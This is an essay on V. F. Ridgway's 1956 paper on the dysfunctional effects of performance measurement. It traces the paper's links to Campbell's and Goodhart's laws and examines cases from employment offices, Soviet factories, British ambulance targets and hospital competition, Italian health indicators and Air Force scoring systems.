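# Ridgway's 1956 Paper on the Harmful Effects of Performance Measurement

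## The 1956 paper and its place before Campbell's and Goodhart's laws

"Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements" is an eight-page article that V. F. Ridgway published in September 1956 in the second issue of *Administrative Science Quarterly*, an American journal on how organizations work. Ridgway argued that judging people's work by a single figure, a set of figures or a combined score can lead them to act in ways that hurt their organization. Campbell's law and Goodhart's law, which are more famous and make related claims, both date from the 1970s.

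Ridgway called quantitative measures tools and granted that they are "undoubtedly useful", in a passage quoted in Ness Labs' *The fallacy of “what gets measured gets managed”*. He objected that managers use them indiscriminately and trust them too much because they know too little about the full effects. He warned that "the cure is sometimes worse than the disease". According to *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements*, a summary by Martin, a retired accounting professor, Ridgway ended by asking for more research on how measures affect motivation and behaviour.

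A few terms need fixing before the history. A performance measure is a number by which someone judges how well a person, a unit or a system is doing its work. A dysfunctional consequence is behaviour that such a measure brings about and that works against the goals of the organization using it. The word has meaning only relative to what the organization intended, as Austin (1996), in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, points out. Ridgway discussed three kinds of measure:

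- A **single measure** is one number that stands for the whole of the work.
- **Multiple measures** are several numbers side by side, with no stated rule for trading one against another.
- A **composite measure** is one score that someone makes by weighting several numbers and then adding or averaging them.

An additive composite of the numbers m₁ to mₙ, with weights w₁ to wₙ, is S = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ. One more unit of m₁ then makes up for a loss of w₁/w₂ units of m₂. A library that scores one point for each loan and ten for each new reader treats a new reader as worth ten loans. If it only reports the two counts separately, librarians have to decide for themselves how many loans a new reader is worth.

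### Warnings before 1956

In 1923 the United States Chamber of Commerce set up contests that compared American cities' numbers on fire protection, public health and traffic safety. Clarence Ridley, director of the International City Managers' Association, and his research assistant Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, had doubts about such comparisons. *Holding Accountability to Account* (Rothstein, 2008) traces Simon's interest to a term paper. In 1935 Simon, then a 19-year-old student, interviewed Milwaukee officials who could not agree whether to spend spare parks money on supervising children's play or on upkeep. The school board thought mostly of recreation and the public works department mostly of green space. Simon concluded that no rational decision was possible because the two sides weighted the goals differently.

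In *Measuring Municipal Activities* (1938), Ridley and Simon extended the point to police, fire, health, schools and libraries. They asked whether a library should be judged partly on the quality of the books it lends, and whether a mortality index should value the lives of the old, small children and working adults equally. Even with good answers, a city would need to weight its separate results to reach an overall judgment. Two cities' results might also differ because their departments faced different conditions, even if they worked with equal effort and skill. As Rothstein recounts them, these objections concern what numbers can measure. They don't address Ridgway's question of how a librarian acts once she knows that someone is counting the loans.

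The sociologist Robert K. Merton had come closer to that question, though he was not writing about measurement. His 1936 essay on the unanticipated consequences of purposive action described the "imperious immediacy of interests", in which a person cares so much about the immediate result he foresees that he does not consider any others. The Lowdown Blog (2018) later applied the phrase, fairly, to companies that cut long-term research for the sake of the quarterly report. Merton's 1940 essay on bureaucracy, reprinted in his *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1949), fits Ridgway's subject better. It describes how an organization writes rules to make its officials act consistently, and the officials gradually shift their loyalty from the organization's aims to the details of the rules until, in words that Rothstein quotes, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". Merton called this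 the displacement of goals. Ridgway's account of the single measure is very nearly the same, with a monthly quota in place of the rule.

In *The Impact of Budgets on People* (1952), Chris Argyris described factory supervisors who saw the budget as a way to pressure them, united against management, and protected their own department's figures at the plant's expense. Only months before Ridgway's article, the first issue of *Administrative Science Quarterly* included Joseph Berliner's study of Soviet managers working to output targets. Psych Safety's entry on *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* therefore calls Ridgway's article an early and widely cited statement of the problem rather than the first, and notes that later reviews pair it with Merton and Argyris.

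Ridgway collected problems that other people had already observed, in places such as Soviet factories and the public employment office studied by the sociologist Peter Blau. He did no fieldwork of his own for the article. His useful contribution was to arrange these observations by kind of measure, because a manager who hears that one number has misled the staff will naturally propose several numbers, and then a weighted score. Ridgway examined both remedies and found problems with each.

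### From Campbell to Strathern

Donald T. Campbell, an American psychologist who became the leading methodologist of programme evaluation, developed his law in stages, starting with two works that did not yet state it. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, urged governments to try out social programmes as experiments and drop those that failed. He expected administrators to resist, and wrote that if the data threatened them personally, "the measurement system will surely be sabotaged in the innumerable ways possible". His checklist of things that can spoil an experiment also included the effect that publishing a social indicator has on later readings of it. In a talk two years later, published as Campbell (1991), *Methods for the Experimenting Society*, he treated it as a truism that measurement is itself a "change agent".

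Jerome Ravetz came close to the same idea in *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* (1971). He was interested in how skilled people can carry out a task with complex and subtle goals, such as research, correctly in form while putting their own ends ahead of its goals. He discussed how people game systems in general and did not formulate a law about indicators.

Campbell stated the law in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he had presented at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure they will face to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell counted these as two laws, one about the indicator and one about the social processes. He called them pessimistic, said they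 held "at least for the U.S. scene", and described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal". Later writers, including Austin and Rothstein, usually quote the sentence from a 1979 version and omit those reservations.

Campbell's example for the first law was Chicago, where people trusted the census but not the vote totals, even though voting had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. He thought they were right, because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, whereas hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until recently, so there was little reason to falsify it. He used the police to illustrate both laws. Where officials judged departments by their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved, some officers failed to record complaints, or recorded them only after solving the case. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick had also found that a burglar caught in the act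 could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, and he believed that many of these confessions were false. These practices made the clearance rate worthless as a statistic, and the exchange of confessions for lighter sentences also made sentencing unjust.

Campbell cites Ridgway's 1956 article twice, misspelling his name as "Ridgeway" both times. In the first citation, directly after discussing Blau's study of an employment office, he notes only that Ridgway's "pessimistic essay" offers "still other examples". In the second, he admits that many commentators, including himself, assume that using several indicators, all admittedly imperfect, will ease the problem, and adds that Ridgway "doubts this". Ridgway was therefore a source for Campbell as well as a forerunner, and a critic of a remedy that Campbell had favoured. It would be an overstatement to say that Campbell's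 law derives from Ridgway, because Campbell supported it with sociological studies of how public statistics are produced, and most of his cases have nothing to do with Ridgway. Both men did, however, rely on Blau and on the literature about Soviet industry.

Charles Goodhart, a British monetary economist, wrote "Problems of Monetary Management" for a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia. The paper dealt with the new policy of setting targets for the money supply. In it he remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once the authorities use it to control the economy. According to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, Goodhart himself has called this a throwaway remark. For example, a central bank notices that the stock of money and total spending move together, so it caps the stock of money to restrain spending. Banks and borrowers then shift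 their business into kinds of credit that the official definition leaves out, and the old relation no longer holds. This can happen without anyone judging another person's work or falsifying a figure. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, makes a similar distinction between Campbell, who was looking at people who exploit a metric, and Goodhart, who was looking at how an inference about a system fails when the rules change. The economist Robert Lucas generalized the latter point in 1976, in what economists now call the Lucas critique.

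Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". Kerr argued that organizations very often reward conduct they would like to discourage and fail to reward the conduct they want. For instance, universities hope for good teaching but promote people for their publications. One of the causes he named, a fascination with "objective" criteria, is close to Ridgway's concern, but Kerr's subject was rewards, which can be misdirected even when no number is involved.

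The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the sentence that most people now know as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appeared in her 1997 article on the auditing of British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, records that she was writing about examinations and adapting a line that Keith Hoskin, a historian of accounting, had published the year before. Her version leaves out monetary economics and is much closer to Campbell's law. Campbell had already discussed a scheme in Texarkana that paid teaching contractors by their pupils' gains on a test, which led the contractors to teach the answers. He wrote that test scores may be good indicators under normal teaching, but "when test scores become the goal of the teaching process" they stop being informative and also distort the teaching.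 Strathern's sentence covers only the loss of information, so a reader who knows the law from her wording alone will miss the damage to the work itself, which was Ridgway's whole concern.

Jeffery Rodamar argued in the magazine *Significance* in 2018 that Campbell's law came before Goodhart's. According to *Goodhart and Campbell converged independently because postwar technocratic governance created the conditions*, a note on his argument, Campbell gave talks in May and October 1974, with precursors back to about 1969, and Goodhart's papers belong to a conference of July 1975. Manheim and Garrabrant also allow, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (2018), that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence". The best-known text of Campbell's law is dated December 1976, after Goodhart had spoken, so the case for Campbell rests on the talks and the earlier precursors. The text's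 reference list gives the case some support, because Campbell dates one of his own forthcoming articles there "probably 1975", which suggests a draft from 1974 or early 1975.

The dispute over priority is usually between Campbell and Goodhart and omits Ridgway, who published almost eighteen years before the Visegrád conference. His earlier date does not by itself settle the dispute, because Campbell's claim that corruption grows with use is bolder and more general than Ridgway's warning that side effects may outweigh benefits, and Ridgway had predecessors of his own. His article does undermine the explanation in the note on Rodamar that decades of government by numbers had made the insight almost inevitable by the mid-1970s. Body counts in Vietnam and the failures of economic management may explain why the idea caught on then, but they cannot explain its origin, since Ridgway had found enough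 evidence for a version of it by 1956. The citations establish Ridgway's influence on Campbell. There is no comparable evidence that Goodhart or Kerr had read him, so he can be called only their predecessor.

### "What gets measured gets managed"

Ridgway is also linked to the slogan "what gets measured gets managed," which people usually credit to the management writer Peter Drucker. An article from Ness Labs denies that Drucker ever said it and quotes a contrary passage from *The Effective Executive*, in which he held that nobody can measure knowledge work the way they measure manual work. The article suggests that the idea "probably originated" with Ridgway in 1956 and lost its warning as people passed it on. The evidence for this is thin, since the article's long extract from Ridgway does not contain the phrase or anything like it.

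A longer version of the slogan does contain a warning, but it comes from a much more recent source. In *The rule is simple*, a column for the *Observer*, Caulkin (2008) called the short form a platitude and gave what he described as the "full proposition": what gets measured gets managed even when measuring it is pointless, and "even if it harms the purpose of the organisation to do so". A few lines later, he separately mentions Ridgway as an academic who had noted the harm caused by managers' habit of reducing their concerns to numbers, but he does not attribute the proposition to Ridgway. Because the two passages are so close together, a hasty reader could easily mistake the proposition for a quotation from Ridgway.

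Caulkin thought the slogan was true as a description but dangerous as advice. His main example came from the economist Carol Propper and her colleagues, who had studied competition between hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. Under competition, hospitals shortened their waiting times, which buyers of care could see, but deaths after emergency admission for a heart attack rose without anyone tracking them. Ridgway held something like the slogan's descriptive claim. In a sentence that Austin quotes, he warned that people will probably read even figures meant purely for information as "definitions of the important aspects of that job or activity". He noticed early what the slogan describes, but there is no sign that he coined it. He had certainly read Drucker, and by Martin's account he used Drucker's 1954 list of objectives for a business as an example of the advice to use many measures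 at once.

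## Work judged by a single number

Ridgway's main example of a single measure comes from an American public employment office, where interviewers tried to match job seekers with employers. He took it from Peter Blau's 1955 book on two government agencies, later revised as Blau (1963), *The dynamics of bureaucracy*. Managers rated the interviewers on how many interviews they held. According to Martin, the interviewers hurried, and very few applicants got jobs. Austin points out that even earnest interviews are worth nothing if nobody contacts employers. The interviewers may well have been working harder than before.

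The office also tried other measures. According to an online summary of Austin's book, managers wanted to know whether people were still in their jobs six months later, but employers who had filled a vacancy had no interest in answering questions. Managers therefore counted placements and compared them with the number of interviews. Interviewers then placed unqualified people and destroyed the records of interviews that had led nowhere. The summary dates this to the 1950s. It does not mention the earlier count of interviews alone, but the new measures probably replaced it. It also gives no figures, so the new measures may still have been an improvement.

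When an interviewer hurries, her count is still accurate, but destroying records makes the figure itself false, which is the corruption that Campbell's law describes. Most of Ridgway's cases are more like hurrying, so honest record-keeping would not have prevented them.

### Monthly quotas in agencies and factories

Investigators at Blau's other agency, which enforced the law, had a quota of eight cases a month. According to Martin's summary, they picked quick and easy cases towards the end of the month to reach eight, while more urgent but harder ones were delayed or made no progress. The monthly deadline did as much harm as the count. An investigator with seven cases closed and a week left would get no credit that month for starting a three-week case.

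Factory managers with a production quota did much the same. At the end of the month, they filled the easy orders, regardless of which orders had arrived first. Others, under pressure to set monthly production records, neglected repairs and maintenance. Neglected maintenance is harder to detect than a late order, because the machines may run well for months and then fail under a different manager. Ridgway's last factory example is standard costing, in which accountants compare what a product actually cost with what it should have cost. Managers spent a great deal of unproductive time arguing about how to divide up overheads and explaining away the differences.

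Ridgway also used studies of Soviet industry, where the authorities judged plants largely by their output. Soviet specialists had reportedly concluded by 1940 that no single measure of a firm's success was adequate. David Granick, an American economist who had studied Soviet management through its newspapers and trade magazines, later visited the country. In *The Red Executive* (Granick, 1961), he reports that a regional administrator told him a key way to change plant managers' behaviour was to tie their bonuses to the new rules. Granick also observed that a Soviet manager could sell everything he produced. A plant that let quality slip to reach its output target would therefore not have lost customers, as an American plant might.

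When Granick described Soviet managers to people who knew American business, they told him that American managers got around formal rules in the same ways, so central planning may not fully explain such behaviour. He was careful not to take the comparison too far, and admitted that often nobody knew which management practices were typical, even in the United States.

Ridgway's cases show that a single measure can misdirect people's work. They don't show how often this happens, because he chose cases in which something had gone wrong. They also don't show whether these organizations would have done better with no measure. Ridgway had no similar office without an interview count to compare with the one Blau studied, for example, and no placement figures from before the counting began.

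### How effort moves towards the measure

The cases do share a mechanism. Austin starts from the fact that an employment contract leaves most of the work unspecified, because neither side knows in advance what the job will require. The employee soon knows more about the job than her employer, who cannot easily check whether she is doing it well. A single number is an unreliable check because it usually reflects only some of her tasks, while the value of her work depends on both how much effort she makes and how she divides it between all of them.

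An invented example shows how large the effect can be. An interviewer has 36 hours a week for clients. Full service, which includes telephoning employers, takes two hours per client and finds work for half of the clients. A brief interview takes half an hour and finds work for one client in 36.

| How she spends the week | Interviews | Placements |
|---|---|---|
| 36 hours of full service | 18 | 9 |
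| 18 hours of each | 45 | 5.5 |
| 36 hours of brief interviews | 72 | 2 |

If the interviewer moves entirely to brief interviews, the number of interviews quadruples and placements fall by more than three quarters. Each hour she shifts to brief interviews adds 1.5 interviews and loses about a fifth of a placement. The example assumes, however, that she was already working all 36 hours. Had she been idle for half the week, pressure to hold more interviews might have led her to give more people full service, and placements would have risen. A measure can increase effort as well as redirect it, and whether it does good depends on the balance between the two.

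In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom turned this reasoning into a theorem about pay, in an article called "Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses". Their employer cannot see how an employee divides her effort, and pays her according to a measured result. In its simplest form the contract is

w = s + bx

where w is her pay, s a fixed salary, x the measured result and b the amount she earns for each unit of it. A larger b is a stronger incentive. Suppose that two tasks compete for her time, that she finds them equally tiring, and that only the first raises x. An hour on the first task then earns her money and an hour on the second earns nothing, so any b above zero moves all her effort to the first. If the employer needs both tasks done, and she would do a reasonable amount of each for a salary alone, the best value of b is zero.

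Economists had already argued for weak incentives because measured results depend partly on luck and employees dislike risk. Holmström and Milgrom's result holds even if the employer measures x perfectly and the employee doesn't mind risk. In less extreme cases, where some effort stays on the second task, b should be above zero but low. It should be lower the more valuable the second task is, the harder it is to measure, and the more it competes with the measured task for time and attention. Strong incentives suit jobs that one number covers almost completely. The coal and iron ore loading that the engineer Frederick Taylor studied comes close, since the men did little besides move weight. An employer can also split the work, giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another.

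Suppose the interviewer in the invented office cares about her clients and values the satisfaction of finding one a job at $10. If she moves an hour from full service to brief interviews, she loses about $1.94 worth of satisfaction and earns one and a half bonuses. She will therefore keep giving full service if the bonus is below about $1.30 an interview and switch if it is higher. If she didn't care about her clients at all, a bonus of one cent would be enough to make her switch.

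The case for weak incentives depends on people doing some of the unmeasured work without being paid for it. If they would not, a flat salary may buy very little work. Defenders of targets usually make this argument, and British health policy has provided a test of it.

### Ambulance targets in the United Kingdom

After 1998, when power over health services passed to separate governments within the United Kingdom, all four countries set ambulance crews the same target of reaching 75% of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Only England attached serious consequences to the target. From 2002 to 2005, the English government published a rating of zero to three stars for each ambulance trust, the public body running a local service. It named the zero-star trusts as failing and put their chief executives' jobs at risk. The rating combined several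 targets, but the eight-minute one was the hardest to meet. Bevan and Hamblin (2009) treated the difference between the countries as a natural experiment in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*.

In England the number of trusts meeting the target rose from 3 of 32 in the year to March 2001 to 26 of 31 four years later. In London, the share of these calls reached in time rose from about 40% to 75.1%. Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland all stayed below 60% on average. Wales is the best comparison because its target was due in the same year as England's, while the other two were due several years later. When the Welsh service missed 75%, its government lowered the target to 65% and then to 60%, and the service missed those as well. The service was spending more per head than rural services in England.

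The English figures also cover the less urgent calls, categories B and C, which had a longer time limit of 14 minutes in urban areas and 19 in rural ones.

| Standard | Weight in the star rating | Trusts meeting it, 2000–01 (of 32) | Trusts meeting it, 2004–05 (of 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 26 |
| 95% of category A calls within the longer limit | Key target | 19 | 25 |
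| 95% of category B and C calls within the longer limit | Minor target for most of the period | 13 | 7 |
| 75% of category B and C calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

The last year's figure for the minor target is not strictly comparable, because the government dropped category C from it halfway through the year. Even so, the pattern is close to what Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts, with improvement concentrated where the rating gave most weight. It is also better than Ridgway's cases would suggest, since the eight-minute figures for less urgent calls hardly moved rather than collapsing. Some of the improvement came from real changes in how services worked. In Essex, for example, new managers improved staffing, bought vehicles and equipment, and reorganized care outside normal hours.

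Some of the reported improvement was false. The health inspectorate plotted response times and found suspicious jumps around eight minutes. For the clearest cases, it used the number of calls answered in the eighth minute to predict the number in the ninth, and usually found that the recorded number fell outside the range expected by chance. Staff had "corrected" times in about a third of trusts. The inspectorate estimated that the worst of these corrections improved a trust's figure by at most 6%, against gains of up to 20% since 1999, so falsified times cannot explain the whole improvement. The effects of other problems are harder to estimate. Trusts decided for themselves which calls belonged in category A, and the share they included varied fivefold. Staff also alleged that some trusts had moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more calls within eight minutes.

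Bevan and Hamblin would keep strong targets despite the gaming. They point out that gaming was also common in planned economies, citing later work by Berliner among others, and argue that people will game any measure they take seriously. They think a measure that gives nobody a reason to cheat will probably not change anyone's work either. They would build checks against gaming into the system from the start, which the English government had failed to do. In 2006, four years after the problem came to light, an audit found that six of the 31 trusts had still not recorded response times accurately.

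Bevan and Hamblin's evidence supports them on response times. The English services evidently had room to improve, and in that situation a strong incentive draws out extra effort. It is less certain that patients benefited. The target had a medical basis. A Scottish study of cardiac arrests outside hospital found that 6% of patients whom crews reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital, and estimated that 8 to 10% would have survived if crews had arrived within eight or five minutes. But the star ratings did not include survival, and Bevan and Hamblin could not show that it had risen along with the response figures. A comparison of four countries also cannot separate the effect of public shaming from that of the threat to chief executives' jobs, a limitation they acknowledge for star ratings in general.

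### Hospital competition and heart-attack deaths

To find out whether unmeasured work suffers, a researcher needs a figure for it that managers were not trying to improve. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003), the study of hospital competition that Caulkin used against the slogan about measurement, used such a figure for quality, the death rate among patients admitted with a heart attack. From 1991 the British government made hospitals compete for contracts from the public bodies that bought care. These buyers could see prices and waiting times but had little information about the quality of treatment. The study used data from 1991 to 1999 to compare hospitals that had many rivals within 30 minutes' drive with hospitals that had few.

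Heart-attack deaths suit this purpose because, as Mordoh (2011) notes, they are fairly common and hard to conceal, and hospitals have less scope to choose their patients in an emergency. They have more scope in planned surgery. New York State began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations in 1989, and by 1992 it had the lowest rate in the country after adjustment for how ill the patients were. But other researchers cited by Bevan and Hamblin found that compulsory reporting gave surgeons and hospitals a reason to turn away the most difficult cases.

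In British areas where hospitals had more rivals, the shorter waits that Caulkin described came with higher death rates. The timing strengthens the case that competition was responsible. The government promoted competition until 1995, then played it down, and discouraged it after 1997. The gap in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was widest around 1995. Propper and colleagues estimated that, over the whole period, the extra deaths more than cancelled out the benefit of better medical technology, which Hospital Healthcare, a trade publication, put at 7%.

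This is much stronger evidence than Ridgway had, since it includes hospitals under less pressure and follows them as the pressure rose and fell. Competition could still be defended, because hospitals may have let emergency care decline while improving services for which buyers were more willing to switch hospitals. Propper and colleagues acknowledged that overall quality could even have risen. The competition also did not include a numerical target for waiting times, so the study is more relevant to the mechanism behind Ridgway's cases than to targets themselves.

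A later reform had the opposite result. From 2006 hospitals in England competed again, but the government fixed the prices, so a hospital could win patients only by offering better care. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010), in *Death by Market Power*, found that patients in areas with more scope for competition were less likely to die and went home sooner, while their treatment cost no more. The most likely reason for the difference is that hospitals in the 1990s could win contracts by cutting prices, and could make up the money by spending less on care that buyers did not see.

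## Several measures, combined scores and figures kept only for information

When one number misleads, the natural remedy is to add figures for what it leaves out. If the buyers of hospital care in the 1990s had seen death rates as well as prices and waiting times, hospitals would have found it harder to save money on emergency treatment. By 1956 many writers on management had recommended using several measures. Drucker, for example, called for a "balanced stress on objectives" in *The Practice of Management* (1954). Martin lists the eight areas in which Drucker wanted a business to measure itself: market standing, innovation, productivity, physical and financial resources, profit, managers' performance and development, workers' performance and attitudes, and public responsibility.

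Ridgway objected that such a list leaves each person to judge whether a gain in one area is worth a loss in another. Suppose a plant manager can spend the same money on training supervisors or on a new machine. Each choice would improve a different figure on Drucker's list, but she cannot learn from the list which one the company would prefer. To compare any two plans, she would need to know how much a gain in each of the other seven areas is worth relative to a gain in the first. If she guesses these values wrongly, the figures she works on may rise while the company as a whole does worse. She can also escape pressure to improve one figure by putting less effort into another.

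Her guess may still be better than any weights head office would choose, because she knows the plant. Ridgway's objection is strongest when several people have to guess and their guesses differ, as those of the parks and school officials did in Simon's Milwaukee study.

*The Consequences of Performance Measurement Systems in Multilevel Governance Health Systems* (Rotondo, Giovanelli and colleagues, 2026) studies Italy's health service through interviews with 13 officials and managers and four focus groups with 120 health professionals. The Italian state judges the regions on 88 indicators and compares hospitals on about 200 more. The regions set targets for hospitals and local health authorities, which in turn set targets for their departments. One general director counted 600 indicators. Another complained that nobody could reconcile the region's demands to increase production, cut waiting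 lists and reduce drug prescriptions. Treating more patients usually shortens waiting lists, but it also normally means prescribing more drugs. Rotondo and colleagues call this problem "measurement overload".

The regions weighted their own targets, but the weights did not match the state's priorities. The state's two systems measure only care, whereas the regions gave, on average, 38% of the weight to health indicators and 62% to administration and finance. One head physician had received ten objectives for the coming year, none of which concerned services to patients.

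Italian managers seem to have chosen between the competing demands by considering the consequences. An executive from a region under state supervision said the region put one set of national indicators first because its funding depended on them. Regions on recovery plans, which the state requires when deficits are large, gave that set an average of 26.6% of the weight in their own scoring, compared with 19.9% across all regions. Ridgway was right that a list of measures without agreed weights leaves people to set their own priorities, and they may put first the measures on which their superiors are most likely to punish poor results.

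Rotondo and colleagues did not measure whether patients fared worse as the number of indicators grew. They suggest that the extra paperwork may take time away from patients, but their evidence for overload is what managers and staff told them. Managers also described benefits. One director used the figures to challenge senior doctors who threatened to shut down services unless they got more staff. A long list of indicators can evidently be useful for reference even if nobody can work towards all of them.

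### Combined scores in the Air Force

Whoever designs a composite measure has to state how much weight each part of the work carries, so managers do not have to guess. Ridgway saw this as an advantage. A manager who neglects one part of the work to improve another can see how much the neglect will lower her score, and if the weights are right, she will have less reason to do it.

Ridgway discussed two composite scores. The American Institute of Management used one to rate and rank corporate managements, and he reported no harm from it. Martin points out that these ratings came from outside the companies. Managers may have had little reason to change their work for a score that their own superiors had not set, but Ridgway may also have had no information about how they reacted.

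The Air Force used the other composite score, which Ridgway linked to tension, conflicts of roles and values, low morale, antagonism between crews and distorted communication. Only distorted communication resembles gaming. The others are strains between people that could occur even if every crew reported its results honestly and divided its effort as the Air Force wished, so they need a different explanation from the one that fits Blau's interviewers.

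Martin names neither the study nor the unit. The Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers, had a scoring system from about 1949 that fits the description, but its connection with Ridgway's case is a guess. According to Zinnecker's *An Investigation of the Management Control System of the Strategic Air Command* (1964), the command scored about 40 items each month and combined them into one percentage for each unit. Flying operations carried about 45% of the points, equipment about 35%, and the profits of the officers' club bar a few points. The largest item for bomber units was accuracy in simulated attacks on American cities. The crew signalled by radio when it would have dropped its bomb, and a ground station worked out where the bomb would have landed.

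Stated weights sometimes worked as Ridgway hoped. The Tactical Air Command, which later copied the system, wanted to stop mechanics from stripping parts from one aircraft to get another into the air on time. It deducted more points for stripping a part than a unit could gain from an on-time take-off, so the practice could no longer raise a unit's score.

However, the designers had not foreseen every such choice. Before one training flight, the navigator of a B-47 bomber found that his radar was not working. Repairs would have taken several hours, and the unit worked out that it would lose fewer points by sending the aircraft up on schedule. The crew flew but could do none of its planned training, and the technicians lost time they could have used to repair the radar. In another wing, units earned points for the number of suggestions their men submitted. One squadron commander ordered every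 man to write a suggestion, whatever its quality, and handed in enough each month to earn full points.

Zinnecker also interviewed officers and found rivalry much like that in Ridgway's case. One officer said the falsified records and "back-stabbing" in his command began when the scores were introduced. Zinnecker blamed the ranking of units against each other and proposed that commanders no longer see other units' scores. This explanation is plausible because a unit can rise in a ranking only if another falls, which gives units a reason not to help each other. Within a single wing, the same system could encourage cooperation. One operations officer spent almost a quarter of his working time helping the maintenance section with electronic equipment. He believed this raised the section's score and let his own crews finish their training sooner.

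A composite score makes ranking easy, since separate measures seldom put units in the same order. But ranking crews on bombing accuracy alone would probably cause similar resentment, so the Air Force case is better evidence against ranking colleagues than against combining measures.

Most of the officers nevertheless thought the scores did some good. All those from the Strategic Air Command said their units carried out their mission better because of the system, although eight of 14 thought their units used resources less economically. Few of them had seen their unit work without it. Officers in the Tactical Air Command had, and 16 of 17 thought it had helped the mission. Fourteen of those 16 also thought it had made their units more economical. None of the officers had an independent measure of readiness for war against which to check these opinions. The command held unannounced inspections,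 however, and its comptroller, General Albert Pearl, wrote that low scores were a fairly good guide to which units would do badly in them. His evidence is more direct than the officers' opinions, but he was defending a system that his own office ran.

### How a weighted sum can mislead

Even if everyone reports honestly and nobody resents the ranking, adding measures together can lead people to make the wrong choices. In an invented example, a factory manager divides 10 units of effort between output, x, and upkeep of the machines, y. The true value of her work is x times y, because neither output nor upkeep is worth much without the other. Head office measures both correctly and scores her on 0.6x + 0.4y.

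| Output x | Upkeep y | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 7 | 3 | 5.4 | 21 |
| 9 | 1 | 5.8 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |

Each unit of effort that she moves from upkeep to output adds 0.2 to her score, so she scores highest by abandoning upkeep, which leaves the factory worth nothing. Different weights would not solve the problem. If upkeep had the larger weight, she would abandon output instead, and if the weights were equal, every division of her effort would score 5. No weighted sum of x and y singles out the even split, because more of one can always make up for less of the other.

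Head office could cap the points. If it gave no credit for output or upkeep above five units each, the even split would score 5 and full effort on output would score only 3. The Tactical Air Command did something similar with its training item, which counted the share of combat-ready crews that had completed a minimum amount of each kind of training. A crew that had met one minimum could earn nothing more for the unit by repeating the same exercise. But to set the cap in the right place, head office must know roughly how output and upkeep combine, and if it knows that, it could simply tell the manager how to divide her time. If she had received the two figures without weights, she might have chosen the even split herself. The formula spared her the guesswork that worried Ridgway, but it also left her no reason to use her own judgement.

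A recent attempt to put the conflict between measures into a formula runs into the same difficulty. The model comes from van de Poll (2026), in *Structural versus Allocative Inefficiency Across Organizational Settings*, and concerns organizational mechanisms such as approval steps, bonuses and reporting rules. Each mechanism has an effect b on every performance indicator, which is positive if the indicator improves and negative if it gets worse. The model then defines

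M = the sum of the effects, ignoring their signs

D = the sum of the effects, keeping their signs

C = 1 − |D|/M

Here M is the mechanism's total influence, D is its net effect, and C is its "internal conflict", the share of its influence that cancels out. If an organization puts effort E into the mechanism, the mechanism contributes E × M × (1 − C) to performance. From this, van de Poll argues that organizations that keep adding controls and indicators create conflict that they cannot remove by managing effort better.

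The contribution simplifies to E × |D|, because 1 − C equals |D|/M and multiplying that by M gives |D|. Conflict therefore adds nothing to the net effect, which already accounts for the cancelling. Taking the absolute value also loses the sign of D, as two invented approval steps show.

| Effects on safety, speed and cost | M | D | C | Contribution per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5, −3, −1 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 1 |
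| +1, −4, −1 | 6 | −4 | 1/3 | 4 |

The first step does slightly more good than harm. The second does much more harm than good, yet its contribution in the model is four times as large, and the organization appears to perform better the more effort it puts into that step. Replacing |D| with D would correct this, but C would then be unnecessary.

D also adds effects on safety, speed and cost one for one, although adding them makes sense only if someone has decided how much speed a unit of safety is worth. D is in effect a composite measure with equal weights, and measuring delays in hours instead of days would change both D and C. C may still be useful as a description, since it distinguishes a mechanism that does very little from one whose large effects happen to cancel. But a manager would still have to decide on the weights.

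### Figures collected only for information

Ridgway doubted that managers could avoid the problems of single, multiple and combined measures by keeping the figures but promising not to judge anyone by them, because people would still take the figures as a guide to the important parts of their job. Austin developed this remark into an argument about why such promises fail.

He distinguishes motivational measurement, which managers use to try to change how people work, from informational measurement, which they use only to learn. Informational measurement is most accurate when people behave as though nobody were measuring them. It may help a manager redesign a process or coordinate daily work. For example, a print shop tracks its paper so that it neither runs out nor buys too much.

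Managers can use the same figure for information or to judge employees. If a software project is three weeks late, a manager can use the fact to improve the company's planning, to send more programmers or to decide who gets a pay rise. Employees know this, and know that a future manager may not keep the present one's promise to use the figure only for information. Unless trust is unusually high, they will prepare for the figure to count against them. They also infer from the choice of measures what their superiors care about. Collecting a figure only for information can thus change the work, and the figure may then misrepresent it.

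In its manual, the Strategic Air Command presented its scores as an aid to decisions and a source of information, though it also mentioned evaluating performance. But according to Pearl, the commander used them from the beginning to motivate his subordinates. Zinnecker concluded that explicit instructions about the system's purpose were not enough, because officers judged its purpose by what they saw happen to people who made mistakes.

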